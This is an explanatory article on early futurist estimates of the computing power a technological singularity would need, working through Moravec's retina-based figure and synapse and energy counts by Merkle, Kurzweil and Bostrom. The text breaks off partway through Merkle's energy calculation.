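# How much computing power would a technological singularity need? The hardware thresholds of early futurist writing

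## What is a hardware threshold for a singularity?

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence drives technical change faster than people can follow or predict. A hardware threshold is the computing power that machines would need before such a period could begin, usually given in computing steps per second. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, roboticists, programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers tried to estimate this threshold. Most of them started from the human brain, the only example of general intelligence they had. They estimated how much computing a brain does, then used the rate at which computers were improving to predict the year a machine would match it.

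The idea of a hardware threshold for a singularity combines an argument about what very intelligent machines would do with a trend in the cost of electronics. Both appeared in print in 1965.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how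 to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's definition starts well above the human level, and he had to explain how a machine would get there. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he replied that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

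Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal each other), and he expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than neurons do. He doubted that speed alone would be enough, because a brain does so much in parallel, and concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. But he also argued that neurons are unreliable, so a brain must depend partly on redundancy, and a computer with reliable components might need far fewer operations per second than a brain performs. Cost was the more immediate obstacle. He calculated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would provide more than about a hundred million pounds.

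Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" the meaning it has here. He began speaking about it in the 1980s, according to the economist Robin Hanson, whose *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collects responses to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These entities would then drive progress much faster, in part by creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. At that point, existing models of the future would stop working. John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence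 of the singularity.

Writers have never settled on one meaning of "singularity". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, notes that people now often use the word for the intelligence explosion itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, separates the two because a general economic speed-up, also called a singularity, could happen without any machine designing a smarter one. The distinction is useful for reading the early texts. The explosion is a proposed mechanism in which machines improve machines and each improvement speeds the next, and the singularity is the period that would follow if the mechanism worked.

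### Operations per second and Moore's law

Early writers measured computers in operations per second (ops), a loose term for the number of elementary steps a computer performs each second. Two narrower units recur in their work and in later commentary. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command to a processor, such as an order to add two whole numbers. FLOP/s, the usual unit for supercomputers and AI chips, stands for floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is a step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Without the "/s", FLOP is a total, not a rate, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

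Nearly everyone writes these figures as powers of ten because they are so large. The number 10^14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion. A hundred million MIPS is 10^8 × 10^6, or 10^14, instructions per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

A computer's rating can depend heavily on which steps one counts. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave two ratings for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could, but its general-purpose power was only about a thousand MIPS, a three-thousandfold difference.

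Forecasters relied on the trend known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, studied how many components an integrated circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he put the number at 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and Carver Mead gave the law its name, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

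Moore's law strictly concerns components on a chip, but forecasters of machine intelligence want to know how much computing power a dollar buys. Moravec charted this directly, as the MIPS that $1,000 would buy in each year since 1900. His series begins with mechanical calculators, long before the chip. The amount rose about a thousandfold (ten doublings) from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold (twenty doublings) from 1940 to 1980. Moravec found that it doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

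The trend has continued since, though at a slower rate than that last figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The comparison with Moravec is rough because the unit has changed again. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using less precise numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks graphics chips of the kind used for AI, counts only the chip's purchase price and leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

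### Vinge's hardware condition

Vinge based his forecast largely on this hardware trend. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on improvements in hardware, which had followed what he called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* for this trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

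Vinge gave no calculation for those two years, but he thought it "probably foolish" to expect anyone to create human-equivalent intelligence, let alone something greater, before there is hardware as powerful as a human brain.

He allowed one exception, which he called far-fetched. People might get a human equivalent out of weaker hardware if they were willing to settle for a being that was literally slow, an idea he connected to his own story "True Names" (1981). The exception shows that a threshold in operations per second is a threshold for speed. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that a faster one can run, but more slowly. Suppose that engineers had the right program and a machine with a thousandth of the brain's computing rate. The machine would need about two years and nine months to do a day's worth of human thought. Such a machine would be possible,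 though it might well be useless and nobody would have the patience to debug it.

Vinge thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because writing the software would take many false starts and much experimentation. Good had leaned the opposite way, since his remark about reliable components would put the requirement below the brain's own rate. Neither gave a number for the correction, so the requirement could be above or below the brain's rate by an unknown margin.

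Estimates of the reference point also varied. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and Vinge reported the range of opinion there. Some participants believed that the largest computers of the day were already within three orders of magnitude of a brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, and that the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge took this last possibility seriously and wrote that, if it were true, there might never be a singularity, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

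### Three different thresholds

So far, "enough hardware" has meant enough to match one brain. Writers in this tradition also used it to mean two other amounts, often without saying so.

Brain-equivalent computing is the rate of computation sufficient to do what a human brain does. Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Reaching that rate does not by itself imply any particular pace of progress.

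The take-off threshold is the least computing power with which a machine could sustain its own improvement. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron is called k. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below one, but multiplies without further help if k is above one. Each added layer of uranium raised k a little, and Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between layers 56 and 57. At a k of only 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but the pile illustrates how adding hardware might push a machine past the point where its improvement sustains itself.

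Under that definition, the take-off threshold need not equal the computing power of one brain. It could be lower, since a program that improves programs doesn't need to walk, recognize faces or digest food. It could also be much higher, since progress in computing depends on large communities of engineers. Some early enthusiasts favored a low threshold. In September 1998, the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in the far future of technology, held a two-week discussion of Vinge's ideas, organized by Hanson. In that discussion, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that brain-level computing, or even substantially less, would be enough.

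The remaining threshold is the computing power of all human brains combined, which is meant to mark the scale at which machine thought would outweigh human thought. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, by multiplying 10^16 calculations per second for one brain by ten billion people to get 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and the equivalent of the whole human race around 2049.

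If Good was right that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as a human-level one, and if cost stands for hardware, then brain-equivalent computing and the take-off threshold are at most one doubling apart, or a year or two under Moore's law. Vinge likewise had little doubt that people could build more intelligent beings shortly after the first human equivalent. Anyone who accepts this can use an estimate of the brain's computing power as an estimate of what a singularity requires, which explains how the two amounts came to be conflated.

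### How a brain estimate became a date

If the computing power that a given sum of money buys doubles every T years, it will match a brain's in T × log₂(B/C) years, where B is the estimated computing power a brain needs and C is what the same sum buys now. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from C to B.

For example, on a web page for his 1998 book, *Power and Presence*, Moravec noted that personal computers had passed 100 MIPS in 1997. His target of 100 million MIPS was a million times more, or almost exactly twenty doublings. Personal computers would reach it in 2017 if their power doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself said they would reach it in the 2020s.

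In this sum, the date depends only weakly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years. This helps explain why forecasters could name a decade despite very crude estimates of the brain. Changing the doubling time from one year to two has a larger effect, moving the date by twenty years. The date also depends on the budget. Moravec judged that the largest supercomputers of 1998, at tens of millions of dollars each, were within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. He chose the later date because he thought nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person when people were cheaper. In his view, machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once their "brains"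 cost about $1,000.

The formula gives a date when hardware will reach the threshold. Vinge's condition, taken on its own, makes this the earliest date to expect human-level machines. A forecaster has to make two further inferences to treat it as the date of the singularity.

One assumption is that brain-level hardware brings brain-level software with it or soon after. Moravec came close to asserting this when he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Kurzweil was more guarded. In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview, he said that many observers accepted that the hardware was coming, but that the software was more controversial. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, quotes his statement that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and reconstructs his reason for optimism, which was that knowledge of the brain was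 also growing exponentially, so researchers would be able to copy its methods by the time they had the machines to run them.

The other inference is that human-level machines bring runaway progress. Here the forecaster relies on Good's argument and assumes that each time a machine designs a better one, the next improvement becomes easier to reach, or at least no harder. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the key assumption the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

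## How did Moravec get from the retina to the whole brain?

Moravec reached his figure of 100 million MIPS (10^14 ops) by estimating how much computing the retina does and multiplying by how many times larger the brain is. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do some of the same work. His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold between the mid-1970s and 1998, from 10^12 to 10^14 ops, because he changed his method of comparing brains with computers.

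The project grew out of Moravec's frustration with slow computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled programming stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s, which judges distances by comparing views of a scene from different positions. His laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do this in real time, so he concluded that matching a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

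In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) described writing a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles with a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped. He was almost certain that some other ideas would improve it, but he couldn't reasonably try them because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

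### The estimates of 1976

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared how fast the PDP-10 and the human nervous system can process pictures and how fast they can change state.

The picture comparison starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers. Moravec therefore treated the eye as a camera that produces about ten images a second, each with a million points. A program can process such images with "simple operators", small calculations repeated at every point. One subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each point, which makes edges stand out. The visual cortex, where the brain processes images, is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one such operator. Moravec assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina throughout its depth, so each image would pass through a thousand operators.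 At ten images a second, the cortex would apply 10,000 operators a second, each to a million points.

A tightly written PDP-10 program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 × 256 points. A million points, about 16 times as many, would take 160 seconds. Matching human vision would therefore take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a flexible computer might not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture.

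For the other comparison, he needed a measure of computing that worked for both neurons and transistors. He reasoned that a device that computes a great deal keeps changing state in complicated and unexpected ways, so a stationary rock, which is predictable, does little computing. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its computing power on this measure is log₂(N)/t bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.

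Moravec assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can switch once a millisecond. That allows 2^(40 billion) possible next states, and the base-2 logarithm is 40 billion bits. Dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 different instructions every microsecond, using one of 2^4 accumulators (small, fast storage slots) and one of 2^18 memory locations. The exponents add up to 27, so its power was at most 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this to 8.5 million because many instructions can run in any order with the same result. By these figures, the brain is about 4.7 million times as powerful as the computer, which he described as "about a million times".

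The two results measure different things, so they don't confirm each other even though both are near a million. The picture comparison covers only vision, so a matching figure for the whole brain would be higher. The comparison of states counts the brain's individual components but the computer's complete instructions. Moravec pointed out how much this matters, using a processor with 100,000 devices that switch every 100 nanoseconds. If engineers can rewire it for each task, its potential is 10^12 bits per second, and the brain's 4 × 10^13 is only 40 times as much. Most of the gap therefore came from the overhead of running programs on a general-purpose machine. Anyone doing AI on a PDP-10 had to accept that overhead, but it has more to do with the computers of 1976 than with the brain.

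The PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, so a million of them would run 10^12 instructions per second, the figure Moravec later gave for his 1970s estimate of the brain's computing power.

### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He asked how many steps a robot-vision program needs to do the jobs that the retina is known to do, instead of counting switching events as he had before. Moravec recalled that this gave 10^9 ops for the retina, which he scaled up by neuron count to get 10^13 for the whole brain. For his 1998 book, *Robot*, he kept the retina figure but scaled it up by volume, which gave 10^14.

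Later writers sometimes mix up the versions of Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith (2020) surveyed such estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He credits the 10^14 figure to the 1988 book, but this conflicts with Moravec's own account. He also lists a retina calculation by Ralph Merkle, which gives a result between 10^12 and 10^14.

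Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of *Robot*, set out the revised calculation. A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Some are sensitive to light, and others compare and combine the signals from neighboring points. The ganglion cells, which form the last stage, send about a million fibers down the optic nerve. Each fiber reports differences in brightness, over space or time, in its own patch of the image, so Moravec counted each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. From his experience with robots, he put the cost of one such detection at about 100 instructions. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is by his reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The rest is multiplication:

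- 1 million detections per image × 10 images per second = 10^7 detections per second
- 10^7 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the brain

The retina figure was the same in 1988 and 1998, so the choice of scaling alone raised the answer tenfold. Moravec's own numbers allow a wider range. In 1998 he estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of 1,000, whereas his 1988 result requires 10,000. He described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. Its volume is therefore at most 0.05 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. In a later restatement, which the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, quotes on its website,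 he compared the brain's weight of 1,500 grams with the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina.

| How to scale up from the retina | Brain ÷ retina | Estimate for the brain (ops) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, with Moravec's 1998 figures | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Neuron count, with the ratio his 1988 result requires | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Volume, with the largest retina his dimensions allow | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
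| Weight | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Volume, with Moravec's stated ratio | 100,000 | 10^14 |

Because he scaled by volume, Moravec also credited the average brain neuron with a hundred times the work of a retinal neuron. His retina figure comes to 10 instructions per second for each neuron, while 10^14 instructions per second across the brain's 100 billion neurons comes to 1,000 each.

His reason was that brain neurons tend to be much larger. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so Moravec expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a fair argument against treating all neurons as equal, but it relies on what evolution should have done, and he gave no measurement of how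 computation actually varies with volume.

### Checks against memory and chess

Moravec offered two pieces of supporting evidence, one of them based on memory. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, or 100 million megabytes in total. Throughout the history of computing, machines have had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and the same ratio would give the brain 100 million MIPS.

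This adds little, because the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS gives a speed for the brain only if one already believes that the brain follows it. Moravec thought computers have that ratio because people want machines that work at a human pace, and a machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory. He also listed exceptions, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte.

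His other evidence was Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, the source of Moravec's rating of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Chess is an unusual task for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov, though "hardly anyone else", could apply his brainpower to it with an efficiency of 1/30. Kasparov would then have applied about as much computing power to the game as Deep Blue did, which is consistent with their playing about equally well.

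Nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate for the brain. The same division gives about 1/3 if the brain does 10^13 ops and about 1/30,000 if it does 10^17. Someone who believed either estimate of the brain's power could call the resulting efficiency plausible too. The figure of 16,000 instructions per position also reflects the chess programs of the time, and a better program might have played as well with fewer. Deep Blue did not play as Kasparov did, either. It looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), and its builders had not designed it to think like a person.

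The match does support the narrower claim that a machine with less computing power than Moravec attributed to the brain could beat the best human player at one difficult task. This is evidence against the view that machines need vastly more than 10^14 ops to match people at anything hard, but it doesn't show how much they need for everything else people do.

### How much does the retina do?

Moravec counted only edge and motion detection. If the retina also does other work, his figure of 1,000 MIPS is too low, and multiplying it by 100,000 carries the error into his estimate for the brain.

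The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed readers' comments and his replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Another reader, Paul Hughes, pointed to microtubules, tiny structures inside cells that some people suspected played a part in thought. If they did, he wrote, Moravec would have to raise his estimate by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec replied that he had started from the working retina as a whole, so his estimate already included whatever happens inside its cells, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, added that all cells with a nucleus have microtubules and that he saw no evidence that the brain computes with them.

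Moravec's reply is a good one for the retina, since a program can produce the same output without copying the machinery behind it. But he needed a complete account of that output, and later research has added a good deal to what was known. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who studies the retina, said that it probably has a hundred different cell types, where Moravec had mentioned five, and that it uses almost every chemical messenger known in the nervous system. It also adapts to changes in lighting and to the statistics of its surroundings, over seconds to minutes. The models of 2019 could explain about 80% of the variation in its response to natural scenes.

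Those models are fairly simple and treat each neuron as a single point without internal structure. Meister said that a working model of the whole retina would need, in the extreme case, one point model for every cell, although modelers could probably use fewer by exploiting regularities. One well-known point model takes 13 FLOP to simulate a millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. Simulating 100 million cells this way would take 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, not counting the synapses. That is about a thousand times Moravec's figure, although his is in instructions rather than FLOP. He could be right about the retina only if short programs can each replace large numbers of its cells.

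No one has yet tested such a program by using it to replace a human retina. People with artificial retinas remain functionally blind. Meister blamed the connection between the electrodes and the nerve fibers, and said researchers generally agree that they could compute the right signals if they could deliver them.

### How typical is the retina?

Another commenter, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina is representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimized and uniform, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which Sandberg thought could have significantly more computing power.

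Sandberg also preferred neuron counts to volume. He wrote that with 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate of 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This seems to be a slip, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller answer, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large. Sandberg's other estimate was higher than Moravec's. He counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16 a second, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure if each signal takes one instruction.

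Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical of the brain and said he would have used another structure if he had known of convincing programs to compare it with. He thought his estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the retina must be thin and transparent and vision is important to survival, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. It could be too low because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which gave evolution more freedom to find better designs there. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". By that standard, his own 1976 calculation, which used 40 billion switching neurons, had also measured the wrong thing.

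The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended scaling up from the retina more firmly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He noted that the brain appears to be highly redundant, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. He saw no reason to expect more redundancy in the retina than in the cortex, and if anything expected less, because edge detection is a low-level task that evolution and learning have presumably optimized further than higher thought. If so, the cortex does less useful computing per neuron than the retina, and scaling up from the retina overestimates the computing power needed to match the brain.

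Bostrom's argument fits a calculation based on neuron count better than one based on volume. He described Moravec's method as finding the capacity of a single neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain. But the 10^14 figure comes from scaling by volume, and with Moravec's 1998 numbers, multiplying by neuron count gives 10^12. Bostrom's point about redundancy is a reason to think that a cortical neuron does no more than a retinal one, so it doesn't justify the higher figure, which gives the cortical neuron a hundred times as much capacity.

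Meister, too, was broadly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on how hard the brain would be to simulate. He did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, but he did think it was less plastic, meaning less able to change with experience. Researchers had looked in it for more sophisticated forms of learning, such as storing images, and had not found them. An estimate from the retina may therefore leave out much of the computation the brain uses for learning. Moravec had a partial answer, since he expected large computers at the factory to do most of a robot's learning and each robot to run a copy of the result. A year after Meister's interview, Carlsmith gave estimates of this kind less weight than those that start from the brain's mechanisms, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

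### Do efficient programs exist for the rest of the brain?

Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron is for very efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without modeling each one. He did not believe that this rate could simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. Roboticists had efficient programs of this kind for edge detection, but nobody had any program for most of what the brain does.

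The computing power a function needs can vary greatly with how it is programmed. In 1976 Moravec estimated that image operators written in interpreted Lisp, which is convenient but slow, would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s as the same operators in hand-written machine code, while special-purpose circuits would need far less hardware. He added that the efficient versions take longer to design. If people could write only inefficient programs for memory, language or planning, the total for the brain would rise by a similar factor.

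Bostrom thought that by the time researchers could simulate simplified neurons and connect them as the brain does, they could probably also replace whole thousand-neuron modules with programs that need less computation, perhaps as little as Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron. But he added that unless they could build these modules without first building a whole brain, they could do this only after human-level AI already existed. In that case, 10^14 ops might be enough for a later, optimized machine, but the first one would need more.

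Moravec's confidence came from evolution, which had produced human intelligence through small steps that were each useful in themselves, in what he estimated was at most about 10^18 survival experiments, failures included. He thought engineers could make the same steps by trial and error, with an occasional look at the biological answers. This gives some reason to expect that people can find suitable programs, but much less reason to expect that each program will need as little computation as edge detection. The programs might also need less. Meister expected human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon than the brain's own, because the brain has noisy synapses and uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable.

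### Adding up 100,000 retinas

Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, treating the brain as that many retinas working in parallel. The same rule gives some odd results for other animals. By his figures, an elephant's brain is about six times the size of a human's, so it would need about six times the computing. Moravec accepted results of this kind, and the chart in his 1978 essay put the sperm whale above the human in computing power. His rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron also made a 100-MIPS computer, like the one that steered Carnegie Mellon's experimental Navlab van along roads, equal to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. These comparisons are defensible because he was estimating the computing needed to reproduce an animal's behavior, clever or not. But the retina was the only piece of nervous tissue he could compare with a working program, and one comparison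 can't show whether the computing needed grows in proportion to the amount of tissue.

Moravec had noted in his 1976 essay that computing power adds up when machines are independent of one another, but the parts of a brain are interdependent. Meister pointed out that signals in the retina travel almost entirely in one direction, whereas the regions of the brain are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one appears in many others. A computer that imitates those regions has to move data between its processors constantly, so it may deliver far fewer useful operations than the sum of what its processors can do. Moravec encountered this problem in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors. He recalled that communication delays kept him from ever getting more than about 40 MIPS out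 of it, while his desktop workstation ran at 20.

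## What do counts of synapses and energy give?

Estimates that start from the brain's parts mostly fall between 10^15 and 10^19 ops, well above Moravec's 10^14. Moravec had asked how much computing a program needs to do the retina's job. Other writers counted the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, or worked out how many signals the brain's energy supply allows. Their results differ widely, mainly because they disagreed about how many computing steps to count for each signal.

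### Counting signals

The count is a product of three quantities:

operations per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave the simplest estimate. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he assumed that the brain has about 10^15 synapses and that each handles about 10 impulses a second, for a total of 10^16 "synapse operations" per second. He introduced this unit because neither MIPS nor FLOP/s seemed to suit a brain.

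Kurzweil reached nearly the same total from different numbers. In a 1992 column for *Library Journal*, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He repeated the calculation in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the result in his Edge interview. In the column he also compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a computer that simulated neurons directly in its circuits and could process 128 million connections a second, and found the brain about 150 million times faster. This comparison at least uses the same unit for both, unlike a comparison with an ordinary computer's instructions.

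Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per synapse per second and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he gave as 10^17. He treated each bit as one operation.

Kurzweil's highest figure, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is 10^19 calculations per second. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second per connection and 1,000 calculations per signal.

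| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total (ops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | 10^14 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^19 |

Bostrom's total is 25 times Merkle's. He assumed half as many synapses, but ten times the firing rate and five times as many operations per signal (½ × 10 × 5 = 25). Kurzweil's detailed figure is 40 times Bostrom's. It assumes a fifth as many synapses and the same firing rate, but 200 times as many operations per signal. Kurzweil's detailed figure is therefore a thousand times Merkle's, and the gap comes entirely from operations per signal, because the differences in synapse count and firing rate cancel exactly.

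The close agreement between Merkle's 10^16 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 is weak evidence for either figure, because the two writers differed tenfold on the number of synapses and twentyfold on the firing rate, and these differences happened to largely offset each other. Multiplying the lowest values in each column gives 10^15, while multiplying the highest gives 2 × 10^20, which is 200,000 times as much.

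Some of the disagreement about firing rates comes from mixing averages with maximums. Merkle's 10 impulses a second is meant as a typical rate. Kurzweil's 200 matches the five-millisecond "reset time" he gave in 2005, which is how long a connection takes to be ready for another signal. A connection that resets in five milliseconds can carry at most 200 signals a second, so using this figure means assuming that every connection in the brain is always working at its maximum rate.

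Rounding can matter too. In the peer commentary on Moravec's paper, Sandberg grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons. He put the number of columns at around 10^8 and assumed that each connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. Allowing 100 signals a second on each link, he got 10^16 signals a second. But 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so the unrounded figure would make the answer nine times as large.

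### What the brain's energy supply allows

Merkle also estimated the number of signals from the brain's energy use, which did not require knowing how many synapses there are or how often they fire. Each nerve impulse uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Dividing the brain's power by the energy of one basic operation gives the most operations it could perform per second.

For the basic operation he chose the movement of an impulse along one millimeter of axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath called myelin, with gaps about a millimeter apart, known as nodes of Ranvier. The impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of cell membrane, which the cell must then recharge, so Merkle calculated the energy as he would for a capacitor, an electronic component that stores charge:

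1. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium ions are also more concentrated outside, which pushes them inward as strongly as another 50 millivolts would. The total is 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts.
2. Cell membrane has a capacitance of one microfarad per square centimeter. (Capacitance is the charge stored per volt.) A small node has an area of 30 square microns, so its capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads.
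3. The insulated stretch between nodes is 500 times as long as the node, but myelin makes its capacitance per unit of area about 250 times lower. It therefore adds twice the node's capacitance, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.
4. The energy stored in a capacitor is ½ × capacitance × voltage². Here that is ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules.
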